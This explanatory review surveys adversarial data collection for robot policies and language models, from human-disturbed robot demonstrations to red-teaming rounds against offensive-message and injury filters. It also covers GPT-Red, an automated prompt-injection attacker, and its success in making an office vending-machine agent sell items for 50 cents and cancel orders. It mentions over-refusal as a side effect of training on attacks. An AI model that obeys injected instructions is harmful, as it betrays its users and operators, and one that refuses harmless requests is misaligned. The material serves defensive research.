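Researchers trained two copies of π0, an open vision-language-action model, one on adversarial data and the other on ordinary data. With nobody interfering, the adversarially trained copy succeeded in every test at the standard table height, compared with 47% for the other copy. At an extreme height that stretched the robot's reach, the adversarially trained copy succeeded 72% of the time and the other 13%. When an evaluator moved the fruit or the plate during the test, the adversarially trained copy succeeded 88% of the time and the other never did. In tests that combined still and moving objects, a copy trained on about a fifth of the adversarial data succeeded 65% of the time,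 compared with 24% for the copy trained on all the ordinary data.

The robot trained on adversarial data also coped better with a fault that the attacker had not used. When the researchers replaced the image from one wrist camera with a blank, this robot still succeeded 55% of the time, while the other robot never succeeded.

### Was it the attacker or the variety?

Much of this large gap may come from where the fruit was. The robot trained on ordinary data averaged 47% because it succeeded in 93% of tests with the fruit near the centre of the table, where the ordinary demonstrations had put it, and in none with the fruit elsewhere. The ordinary demonstrations also used only one table height, while the adversarial ones used several.

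This also affects the tests with moving objects, because the evaluators spread the fruit over the whole table. The robot trained on ordinary data could not pick up a motionless orange from an unfamiliar place, so its score of 0% when someone moved the orange is not evidence of how it handles disturbance.

A better comparison would include a third dataset, in which one operator starts each demonstration with the fruit in a new place and nobody interferes. If a robot trained on this dataset did as well, developers would not need the second person. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

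The results are also imprecise, because the researchers ran each task only ten times in each setting. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The robot trained on all the adversarial data first scored 100% at the standard height with nobody interfering, but succeeded about 90% of the time in that setting in a later comparison.

Adversarial data takes more labour to collect than the recording times suggest. If the second person is present for the whole recording, the adversarial set takes about 127 minutes of people's time, compared with 70 for the ordinary set. In 127 minutes, one person could have recorded about 80% more ordinary demonstrations. Huang and colleagues reply that the attacker needs less skill than the operator and works only intermittently.

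The learner also has to be able to learn from the data it is given. Huang and colleagues trained a smaller model on adversarial data for a different robot, and the robot's gripper wavered when they changed the object's height. They suspect that the model was too small for such varied situations and responses.

### A larger test on three robots

Another group has since used the same procedure on harder tasks. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared roughly equal hours of ordinary and adversarial data on three two-armed robots. An attacker could make any change the operator could undo, such as putting a packed jar back on the table or rejoining two LEGO bricks. The researchers then tested each robot 20 times on each task.

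| Task | Successes with ordinary data | Successes with adversarial data |
|---|---|---|
| Take apart and sort one LEGO structure | 5 | 19 |
| Take apart and sort two LEGO structures | 2 | 6 |
| Pack nine groceries | 4 | 12 |
| Fold trousers | 3 | 14 |
| Fold a T-shirt | 5 | 9 |
| Total out of 100 | 19 | 60 |

These tests measured whether the robots could finish a task, not resist an attacker. The adversarial data helped because robots create their own disturbances. When a jar fell from the gripper, the robot trained on adversarial data picked it up differently, while the other robot kept repeating a failed grasp on a jar that lay on its side.

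Better planning alone would not have solved these tasks. The researchers also let a general-purpose model, GPT-6.2 Astra, control the LEGO robot directly. It usually identified the correct brick to remove next, but it completed the task in only one of nine runs, and that run took 88 minutes.

Kshitiz and colleagues offer an explanation based on the number of distinct moves in each dataset. One such move is taking a box of crackers from the large tray to the medium one. In simulated packing, the box appears in the same four places in both datasets, but the ordinary demonstrations connect those places with three different moves and the adversarial ones with seven. For real packing, the researchers limited the count to places that appear in both datasets and found 72 moves in the ordinary data and 121 in the adversarial data. Varying where objects start would add places, but it might not show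 the robot how to recover from a bad situation.

This makes it less likely that varied positions explain everything, but it doesn't rule it out. The count describes the data rather than what a robot learns from it, and Kshitiz and colleagues did not train a robot on demonstrations with varied starting positions and no attacker. They also trained each policy only once. However, they tested a method that broadens a robot's movements by estimating how uncertain the demonstrators' actions were. On simulated packing tasks absent from training, this method raised success from 62.7% to 64.0%, while adversarial data raised it to 79.2%.

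### How much data an attacker saves

In the simulated packing tasks, a person operated the robot and a program made the disturbances. Kshitiz and colleagues varied the amount of data and measured success on the tasks absent from training:

| Hours of data | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 16.5% | 6.0% |
| 1.3 | 26.8% | 43.2% |
| 2.6 | 46.5% | 60.3% |
| 5.2 | 58.7% | 69.3% |

With the least data, adversarial recordings gave worse results than ordinary ones, probably because a robot has to see a task done properly several times before examples of recovery help much. With more data, adversarial recordings gave about the same results as twice as many hours of ordinary recordings. Huang and colleagues claimed a fivefold saving, but they compared adversarial recordings with less varied ordinary data.

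If a second person had to be present throughout, the extra labour would roughly cancel out a twofold saving in time. Two people working for 2.6 hours would reach 60.3%, and one person working for 5.2 hours would reach 58.7%. A human attacker is therefore easier to justify when the robot's time is scarcer than people's. A program avoids the labour of a second person, but someone still has to put a real jar back on the table.

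Adversarial recordings also need extra preparation. An operator may take a jar out of a box because another object must go in first, which can look like the opposite of "pack the groceries". Kshitiz and colleagues therefore labelled each part of a recording with its immediate goal. They also gave the model a record of its last 120 actions so it could distinguish a first attempt at a grasp from a retry. On long, unfamiliar tasks in simulation, removing the action record reduced success with adversarial data from 57.6% to 41.6%. Using only the overall instruction reduced it to 20.0%.

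The benefit grew when robots went on to practise by themselves. In the real packing task, each robot practised until it had succeeded 20 times, and it trained on those successes as it went. The robot trained on adversarial data needed 28 attempts and improved from 12 to 17 successes in 20 tests. The robot trained on ordinary data needed 82 attempts and stayed at 4 successes. A robot that can recover from a mistake completes more of its practice runs, so it has more to learn from.

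### Recovery data without an attacker

Developers can also create disturbances with less labour. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) describes an older method called DART, which adds noise to the expert's actions so that she must keep correcting small deviations. Adding noise takes no labour, but it cannot change the instruction or put a packed jar back on the table. The paper itself investigates whether developers could construct recovery examples from existing demonstrations.

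*Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026) replaces the second person with a learned policy that adjusts the robot's movements while the operator controls it. The researchers train this policy to help the operator succeed, and they expect its adjustments to prompt recoveries in the situations that most affect success.

Other teams disturb only some of their demonstrations. In the data for *UniTacVLA* (2026), a model that also uses touch sensors, a person interferes in 20% of the demonstrations, for example by turning a slot while the robot is inserting something into it. In one task for *Eye, Robot* (2025), a person moved an eraser, its shelf or both during half of the demonstrations. These proportions don't establish which mixture works best.

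### Does adversarial training make robots worse?

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, argued that robots pay too high a price for robustness. They were studying a different kind of adversary. In standard adversarial training, a computer searches for the small change μ to each input that increases the loss most, and the network trains on the altered input:

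minimise over θ the average of max ℓ(x + μ, y, θ), where μ is no larger than ε

The answer y stays the same, so the network has to learn to ignore the change.

Lechner and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot that follows a person and obeys gestures. After ordinary training, its gesture-recognition network made 2 mistakes over seven test scenarios. It also made 2 after training against changes of one step in each pixel's colour values, which range from 0 to 255. It made 18 after training against changes of two steps, which people cannot see.

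A second network steered the robot using a laser scanner. With ordinary training it handled all seven scenarios, but a computed false reading could make the robot drive towards an object 10 cm away. The researchers then trained the network with a guarantee that the robot would never drive forward if three neighbouring beams detected something within 20 cm, whatever distance up to 3 metres the other beams measured. After this training, the robot handled only five scenarios and failed in a narrow hallway. Two stricter versions of the rule reduced the number of scenarios it could handle to four and then to none.

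In the researchers' account, a network has limited ability to fit everything, so when training forces its errors below a threshold in one region, errors tend to appear outside that region. The steering failures under the first two versions of the rule fitted this account, since they happened only when the robot was driving forward, close to the situations that the rule covered.

Newer methods did not remove the problem. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models on three tasks, including larger networks and better training procedures. The loss of ordinary accuracy was still about ten times the gain in robustness. In a driving simulator, no model trained adversarially to resist tiny changes in pixels could cope with autumn or night conditions after learning from summer and winter images.

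This objection applies only partly to human adversaries. When someone moves an orange, the correct action changes too, and the operator demonstrates the new one, so the robot learns a useful skill instead of learning to ignore part of its input. People also do move oranges, whereas a robot may never encounter a computed change to its camera image. The robots that Duan and colleagues and Kshitiz and colleagues trained with adversaries became better on average at undisturbed tasks, which supports this distinction.

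Training with a human adversary can still cause smaller losses in performance. In the grasping study, the robot that practised alone lifted the round nut in 80% of undisturbed tests, while robots trained with a human adversary averaged 71.6%. Pinto and colleagues' robot became worse with the hand tool, although its average improved by 14 points. Developers who add an adversary can detect such losses by repeating the undisturbed tests and comparing the results for each object.

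## Running rounds of attack and repair on language systems

A person usually has to decide whether an attack on a language system succeeded, unlike with a pull on a robot's bottle, so developers need rules for judging attacks as well as people to write them. People write inputs against a working model until they find some that it gets wrong. Developers retrain the model on those inputs with their true labels, and people then attack the retrained model. Researchers call this cycle *dynamic adversarial data collection*, and each pass through it is a round.

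Two early studies show most of the choices involved. Both are dated because their models were tiny by current standards, but they describe their procedures in unusual detail.

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a filter to detect offensive messages. They started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and ran three rounds of attack, each producing 1,000 offensive messages that the filter had let through. For comparison, they collected a standard set of 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a model.

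Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, wanted a filter that would almost never fail. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and the filter had to block any sentence that introduced an injury. Injuries stood in for the catastrophic failures of more serious systems. They first trained the filter on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. They then ran three rounds, each with a different source of attacks: people writing unaided, a language model that reworded their attacks, and people working with a software tool.

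### Who attacks

Dinan and colleagues used crowdworkers, who are easy to recruit in large numbers. Ziegler and colleagues hired contractors, who tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the better-trained filters. When the researchers attacked the filters with the same tool, they found more blatant injuries, partly because they searched in different ways. A developer who relies on one group of attackers may therefore overestimate a model's robustness, because that group may miss failures that others would find.

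Experts in the subject are harder to find but know what makes a test fair. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, recruited people who write questions for Quizbowl, a quiz in which players may interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions meant to defeat a computer but not a person. Human players answered 89.7% of a sample of these questions correctly, compared with 84.2% of ordinary championship questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions were much harder for computers. A leading quiz system beat a team of human experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions but lost 300 to 30 to a team of similar strength on questions from the first round of attacks.

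### What attackers see

An attacker needs to know at least whether an attack worked. Dinan and colleagues told workers after every message how the filter had classified it, and gave them two tries for each point so they could learn from a failed first attempt.

Wallace and colleagues showed their question writers much more. As a writer typed, the screen displayed the model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. Several writers said afterwards that the most useful thing they learned was which clues were overused. One had written a question about the Congress of Vienna with a clue about Kraków becoming a free city, and was surprised that the model recognised it at once. Rewriting the highlighted words was often enough to make the model answer wrongly, but one writer edited them repeatedly without success and submitted a fairly ordinary question.

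The quiz study had no group of authors who worked without the highlights, so it can't show how much they helped. Ziegler and colleagues compared contractors' work with and without a tool that marked the words most likely to affect the filter's score and suggested replacements. The tool cut the average time to find a failure by about 35% against the original filter and 41% against the final one. Contractors also found the task more frustrating without it. But the highlights may account for only part of the improvement, since the tool also suggested replacements.

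Attacks tailored to one model may not work on another. The quiz authors wrote some questions against a system based on text search and others against a neural network. Questions that fooled the search system also fooled neural networks, including one that nobody had targeted, whose accuracy fell from 54.1% to 32.4%. Questions that fooled the neural network hardly affected the search system. This matters to a developer who wants to keep using the attacks after replacing the model.

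### How to reward them

Dinan and colleagues awarded points that had no cash value and gave bonuses for good effort, so repeating one successful trick earned workers no extra money. Half the time they also assigned a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to vary the messages.

Partway through a round, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the filter on the attacks collected so far, so that old tricks stopped working, and had people attack the new version for the rest of the round. This requires an extra training run, but it discourages repetition whatever the payment scheme.

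The quiz authors competed for prizes, which went to questions used in live matches between people and computers. They had no time limit and could submit a question even if the model answered it correctly, so they had little reason to pass off a bad question as a successful attack. None of these studies compared different rewards, so the case for each scheme rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

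### What counts as a success

The definition of failure determines what the model will learn. Dinan and colleagues asked for messages that would be out of place in a friendly chat between people who had just met online. This broad definition covers many kinds of offence without listing them, but people can reasonably disagree about how to apply it. Ziegler and colleagues used a narrower definition, counting a sentence as injurious if someone died, fell ill, or suffered harm at least as serious as a bruise or a cut. They still needed a separate document to explain unusual cases.

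A developer also has to decide which versions of the model an attack must defeat. After the first round, Dinan and colleagues accepted only messages that got past both the original filter and the latest one. This excluded very few attacks, since fewer than 1% of messages in the second and third rounds fooled the latest filter but not the original. Retraining had therefore created few faults that the workers could find. Ziegler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they replayed attacks on their final filter against earlier versions and found that the attacks fooled those versions nearly as often.

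A filter that produces a score needs a cut-off. While collecting training data, Ziegler and colleagues accepted an attack if the filter gave it less than a 5% chance of being injurious. In the final tests, the filter blocked anything with a chance above about 0.2%, which made it much harder to fool.

### Who checks the labels

Attackers want their attacks to count, so their own labels may be unreliable. Dinan and colleagues still relied on the attackers' judgment to label every submitted attack as offensive, while two other workers checked each harmless message.

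Ziegler and colleagues had contractors label the attacks without knowing where they came from. The unaided attackers were supposed to submit only sentences they believed described an injury, but the contractors labelled just 46% of the 1,492 training examples from these attackers as injurious, compared with 62% of the attacks written with the tool. If the researchers had trusted the unaided attackers' judgment, about 800 of these examples would have taught the filter to block sentences that the contractors didn't consider injurious.

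One label per attack may not be enough. In the final tests, two people labelled each example and a third settled any disagreement. The first two disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary examples but 10.2% of attacks. Developers on a limited budget could therefore label ordinary examples once and spend the savings on second labels for attacks.

The rule for doubtful cases should reflect which mistake is worse. Ziegler and colleagues counted "unsure" labels as injurious during training because they preferred blocking a harmless sentence to missing an injury. A developer of a general chatbot might choose differently, since blocking harmless requests makes the product less useful.

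### How to mix new data with old

A model retrained only on the newest attacks may lose what it learned before. Dinan and colleagues trained each new filter on the Wikipedia comments and the attacks from every round so far, and used validation data to choose how much weight to give each source. They also added nine harmless messages for each offensive one, because a filter trained on attacks alone could succeed by blocking everything.

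The choice of harmless messages also matters. In this study, they came from friendly conversations between strangers, while the attacks used indirect language that often required some knowledge of the world to understand. A filter might therefore learn to treat indirect language itself as a sign of offence. Harmless messages written in the same style as the attacks would make this shortcut less useful.

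When Ziegler and colleagues compared filters, they kept the training set at 166,210 examples by removing one ordinary example at random for each attack they added. Any improvement therefore came from the content of the attacks, not from having more data. By the end, attacks and their reworded versions made up about 11% of the training set. The researchers also tried including each human-written attack three to five times, but this made almost no difference.

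Some attacks should stay out of training, because a model's success on attacks it has trained on doesn't show that it can handle new ones. Dinan and colleagues set aside a tenth of each round for testing.

### When to stop

A natural point to stop is when attackers rarely succeed. In the chat study, workers averaged 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Their attacks had not become weaker, as they might have if workers had lost interest or skill. Of the messages they tried in the third round, 83% would have fooled the original filter, compared with 74% in the first.

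The filter was less secure than the third-round score suggests. Dinan and colleagues next showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it with something offensive. The workers scored 2.89 against the filter trained on all three rounds, because a reply can be harmless by itself but cruel in context. The researchers collected another 3,000 attacks of this kind. It makes sense for developers to change the setting or bring in new attackers, and see whether failures become easy to find again, before concluding that a model is robust.

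Ziegler and colleagues measured progress by how long contractors took to find a failure. Each day they assigned every contractor a filter at random, without saying which one it was, and recorded the hours worked. Contractors using the tool took twice as long to find a failure after the filter's training as before it. A smaller experiment without the tool gave a similar result.

| Average time to find a failure | Original filter | Final filter |
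|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Time per failure is a useful measure because developers can use it to estimate how much work the next round will take. At these rates, finding 1,000 failures with the tool would take about 217 hours before training and 433 hours afterwards. The developer can then judge whether another 1,000 failures are worth that time. The severity of the failures also matters. One researcher rated ten attacks on each filter, without knowing which filter they had fooled, and found those on the later filters somewhat milder.

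But doubling the search time is a modest achievement for a system that is supposed never to fail, since an attacker who needs 26 minutes instead of 13 will still succeed.

### What happened to ordinary performance

Dinan and colleagues scored their filters with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a filter catches most offensive messages and raises few false alarms. The last two columns show the filters' scores after training on three rounds' worth of new data.

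| Test messages | Original filter | Trained on the standard set | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Standard offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from all three rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original filter automatically scores zero because every attack had to fool it, so the comparison between the other two filters is more informative. With the same number of offensive examples, the filter trained on attacks was much better at resisting further attacks by the same kind of worker than the filter trained on standard messages, but worse at detecting ordinary offensive messages.

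The filter trained on attacks did worse on Wikipedia comments because it flagged too many harmless ones. It caught 86% of offensive comments, up from 82%, but the share of its flags that were wrong rose from 15% to 29%. Chatbots can develop a similar fault, called over-refusal, in which they decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Ziegler and colleagues found no such loss. On about 100,000 ordinary excerpts, the original and final filters each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. The original filter blocked 25.5% of harmless sentences, and the final one blocked 24.5%. When people compared stories from the filtered system with unfiltered ones, they liked them about equally, because the language model could generate another sentence whenever the filter blocked one.

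The strict cut-off made the original filter very reliable on ordinary stories before any attacks began, so the test could show little improvement. The test was also too small to detect subtle damage, since with so few misses, even a doubling of the true failure rate could have looked like chance variation. The same cut-off would not suit every system. A story generator can discard a quarter of its harmless sentences with little loss, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be nearly useless.

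### Does the attacker have to be human?

People are slow and expensive, so Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write attacks. They had no automatic way of telling whether a sentence really described an injury, so they rewarded the attacking model when two filters trained on different data disagreed. Often the filters disagreed because one had wrongly blocked a harmless sentence rather than because the other had missed an injury. The attacking model also kept producing similar examples, and they abandoned the idea.

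Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, had more success by training a model to imitate human attackers. One of their tasks was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. In an earlier project, people had spent three rounds writing statements to fool models on this task. Sinha and colleagues trained a classifier on the first round's 16,900 attacks, then trained a second model, the generator, to write more attacks like them. They used the second and third rounds to stand in for future attackers.

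To find out how many human attacks the generator needed, the researchers trained it on samples of different sizes and had it write 10,000 examples each time. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after it also trained on those examples.

| Human attacks used to train the generator | Accuracy on second round | Accuracy on third round |
|---|---|---|
| No generator | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| 100 | 27.8% | 28.9% |
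| 500 | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| 1,024 | 36.5% | 36.1% |
| All 16,900 | 39.1% | 40.1% |

About 1,000 human attacks were enough to make the generator useful on both later rounds, but fewer than 500 were not. The classifier had already trained on all 16,900 human attacks, however, so the experiment does not show that a developer could collect only 1,000. Accuracy also remained low. The best result on the second round, from a more elaborate generator, was 43.4%, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three answers.

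Programs that altered human attacks without learning from them did worse. One that automatically replaced words fooled classifiers in at least 94% of correctly labelled cases, yet training on its output reduced accuracy on the second round to 27.9%. Sinha and colleagues concluded that an attacker's success rate doesn't predict how useful its attacks will be for training. Label accuracy didn't predict usefulness either. The simpler generator's examples helped even though only 39% of a sample had correct labels, compared with 51% for the word-replacing program. The researchers found this surprising and could not explain it.

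Nobody tested the improved classifier against new attacks, so the results show only that it handled old attacks better. Training on generated attacks also reduced its accuracy on the original, non-adversarial versions of the task.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

An imitator learns from a fixed set of attacks, so a model trained on its output may learn to resist only those. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a system at OpenAI in which the attacker keeps learning as its targets improve. GPT-Red automates *red teaming*, or organised attempts to make a system misbehave. It concentrates on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that conflict with what the target's developer or user wants. The instructions may be in a chat message (direct injection) or in material that the target reads while working, such as a web page or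 an email (indirect injection).

The attacker and several defenders train by reinforcement learning on a large set of tasks, such as making slides from a folder of market reports. The training program chooses a forbidden outcome, such as sending private data to a stranger, and one place where the attacker may write. The attacker tries drafts of its attack on a defender, sees how it responds and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing a file that a real outsider couldn't reach.

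The defender then works on the task with the attack in place. The attacker receives a reward if the forbidden outcome occurs, and the defender receives one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it gains little by refusing to do anything. Training then updates both models and the cycle repeats, as in the human rounds but without waiting for people.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders because an attacker trained against only one settled on a narrow group of attacks. An attacker trained against fixed defenders was also less effective against unfamiliar models. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models, so few other developers could copy the method at full scale.

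This approach had a big advantage over the one that Ziegler and colleagues abandoned. A program can often check whether a model has revealed a secret number or run a forbidden command, whereas deciding whether a story implies an injury takes judgement. The models were also far more capable by 2026, so the better reward may not fully explain the success.

### How GPT-Red compares with people

Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which human red-teamers attacked AI systems. They removed the human attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the humans when it had only one try, and better when it could first test its attacks on the defender. GPT-Red did best, with a substantially higher success rate than the human red-teamers.

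The comparison covers only scenarios that people had already devised. Wallace and colleagues say it does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, because people may think of situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

GPT-Red also succeeded outside these scenarios, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved its three goals, which were to make the agent sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

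### How well the defender held up

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time, and then tested the result in several ways.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task kept out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
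| People's attacks from the 2025 competition | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |
| A particularly hard kind of direct injection | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first test is demanding because GPT-5.6 trained only on the weaker half of a set of attacks and then faced the stronger half. The second has a weakness, since the attacker that tested the model had also helped train it. The third used human attacks, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and so could not adapt them to it. Stronger evidence would come from people making new attacks on the retrained model, as it would for the classifier that Sinha and colleagues improved.

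In its announcement, OpenAI claimed six times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct injections. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the comparison was with GPT-5.5, the company's leading model four months earlier. The ratio alone is little guide to the remaining risk, because the failure rate could have fallen from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.

These figures all come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in them. The competition scenarios and one of the direct injection tests came from outside the company, which made it harder to tailor the tests to the model, but OpenAI still ran and graded them. In a proper outside check, independent people or another organisation's trained attacker would choose the attacks and judge the results. OpenAI states in its safety report on the GPT-5.6 models that external testers and human experts looked for gaps in the safeguards, but that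 search covered more than prompt injection, so it does not by itself confirm the figures in the table.

### What people still supply

Someone has to decide what an attacker should try to achieve. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to accept goals described in plain language. Training improved its attacks, even for goals absent from the training data. But the researchers had to choose the goals, which they took from an open-source tool for testing language models. They call human red teaming "highly desirable as a key component" of evaluation and present automation as a complement to it.

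People also supply realistic settings. The workers in the chat study found many more failures once the researchers thought to show them a conversation. GPT-Red can attack only where its training environments let it write, so it can't practice attacking through voice messages unless someone builds an environment that includes them. The GPT-Red team reports that it has so far had less training on images, long conversations and attempts to obtain harmful advice. Users who report failures can reveal settings that developers missed. OpenAI's safety report describes reproducing reported jailbreaks, fixing them and testing again.

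Judging what counts as a failure may be the hardest part to automate. The attackers in OpenAI's experiments commonly exploited ambiguous cases, where a strict automatic check recorded a violation although the defender had only done what a user might reasonably ask. Training on such cases could teach the defender to refuse reasonable requests. People can catch some of these errors by reading a sample of the recorded failures before each retraining. One reader per case may not always be enough, given the 10% disagreement among Ziegler and colleagues' labellers.

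## Whether robustness gained from human attacks carries over to use

A model that is hard to fool in one setting may be easy to fool in another. In the study by Dinan and colleagues, workers found many more failures when they could see a conversation than when they wrote single messages. To learn how far the protection extends, a developer needs several tests, each less like the conditions in which the attackers worked.

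These tests form a rough ladder. The table shows it for an office spam filter that developers have retrained on one tester's disguised scams.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Same attackers | New scams by the same tester |
| New attackers | Scams by a stranger, or by someone who has studied the retrained filter |
| A changed model | A replacement filter that learns from the tester's old scams |
| Ordinary inputs from the same source | Everyday mail at that office |
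| Ordinary inputs from elsewhere | Everyday mail at a hospital |
| Real users | Whatever arrives once the filter is running |

Improvement at one level of testing does not guarantee improvement at the next. It sometimes carries over, as when Huang and colleagues' robot coped with a blank camera image that no attacker had used. But training on attacks can also make a model perform worse at a higher level.

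The size of a gain also depends on the comparison. Most models improve with more data of any kind, so a filter trained on 10,000 attacks may beat its earlier version mainly because it has seen more examples. A fairer comparison is with a copy trained on 10,000 extra ordinary examples.

The most careful experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used small language models that are now obsolete. Their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but researchers have rarely separated the rungs so clearly.

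### New attackers

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected the attacks that Sinha and colleagues' generator later imitated. Writers received a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and kept writing statements until the model got one wrong or they ran out of tries. They did this in three rounds, each against a stronger model. The researchers put some writers' work only in the test set, to see how a trained model handled statements from writers it had not been trained on.

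After training on human attacks, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, improved from 32.8% to 53.7% correct on the whole adversarial test, and from 33.7% to 49.7% on the part written by people who had written none of the training attacks. The gains were 20.9 and 16.0 points, so about three-quarters of the improvement carried over to new writers.

The difference between the two groups was 3 to 5 points for every model trained on all three rounds, though Nie and colleagues call it negligible. The strangers' statements had been no harder for RoBERTa before that training, so some of the improvement probably came from learning particular writers' habits. The true gap is slightly wider than these figures suggest, because they compare the strangers' statements with the whole test, which includes those statements.

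The models did much worse on attacks from later rounds. BERT, the older model that writers attacked in the first round, scored zero on that round's test by design, and 44.2% after training on first-round attacks. The same training raised its score only from 28.9% to 32.6% on second-round attacks, and from 28.8% to 29.3% on third-round attacks. Random guessing would give about 33%. The later writers were attacking RoBERTa, so the design did not force BERT to fail on those rounds. The third round also used passages from new sources, such as news and fiction, but the second used Wikipedia, like the first.

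The robustness carried over unevenly. In a sample of first-round attacks, 38% required reasoning about numbers, such as working out someone's age from two dates. On a separate test of numerical reasoning, training on all the attacks raised RoBERTa's score from 62.1% to 80.6%. On similar tests of negation and misspelled words, the score rose by less than half a point. A developer who knows which tricks the attackers used can roughly guess where the protection will be strongest.

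### A changed model

Collecting attacks can take months, and by then the developer may have a better model. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) tested whether old attacks remain useful. Workers wrote questions that could be answered with a phrase from a Wikipedia passage, and the researchers kept the ones the model got wrong. They built separate datasets against three models: BiDAF, which was the weakest, then BERT and RoBERTa. Each dataset had 10,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

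After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 on questions that had fooled an earlier copy of it. It scored 41.0 after training on 10,000 questions of that adversarial kind, and 39.9 after training on questions that had fooled only the much weaker BiDAF. The BiDAF questions therefore produced 94% of the gain.

The weak model, BiDAF, could not learn from the attacks. After training on questions that had fooled it, it scored 11.6 on new questions of that kind and 20.9 on ordinary ones, compared with 15.7 and 54.3 after training on ordinary questions. Attacks can still be worth saving for a stronger model even if they don't help the current one.

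Some attacks work only because of chance features of the particular copy attacked. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on its original data, without any attacks, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The new copies answered an average of 19% of the test questions exactly right, although the original had answered none correctly. A developer who replays old attacks on a retrained model will therefore see some improvement that the attack data did not cause. The developer should compare the result with a copy retrained without the attacks.

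Nie and colleagues reduced this problem in their second and third rounds by training several copies of the model and picking one at random for each turn, so a trick that worked on only one copy was less likely to succeed.

### Ordinary inputs

Bartolo and colleagues also tested their models on SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions that people wrote without trying to fool a model. RoBERTa scored 82.8 after training on 10,000 of SQuAD's own questions. When it was trained instead on the same number of questions that had fooled a model, it scored 80.0 with questions that had fooled BiDAF, 75.1 with those that had fooled BERT and 72.1 with those that had fooled RoBERTa. To fool a stronger model, workers had to write questions less like the ones people usually ask.

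The loss disappeared when the researchers added the attacks to the full SQuAD training set of about 88,000 questions. RoBERTa then scored between 86.5 and 86.7, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone. Nie and colleagues also saw no loss on the ordinary tests when they trained on their attacks together with about a million ordinary examples.

These comparisons are weakened by the fact that different workers wrote the SQuAD questions several years earlier, with different pay and instructions. If a model learned more or less from the new questions than from the old ones, these differences might be the reason, rather than the attempt to fool a model.

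### A randomised experiment

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed this weakness by assigning workers at random. Of the 984 workers, 741 wrote questions and others checked them. One group of writers tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage.

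All workers earned 75 cents for five questions. Those in the adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

The researchers then built three training sets that differed only in how workers had written the questions. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, for example, those two went into the first set. The second set received two of the same five, chosen at random whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third received two questions about the same passage by workers who wrote without a model. Each set had about 11,300 questions, and the number from any given passage was the same in all three. The researchers did the same for ELECTRA.

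The next table gives RoBERTa's results as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The second and fourth rows are averages of the scores that Kaushik and colleagues report for each test.

| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on questions written to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 48.0% | 42.9% |
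| Bartolo and colleagues' three adversarial sets | 32.8% | 33.5% | 24.3% |
| New ordinary questions | 67.9% | 72.5% | 74.4% |
| 12 outside datasets | 38.0% | 42.6% | 43.9% |

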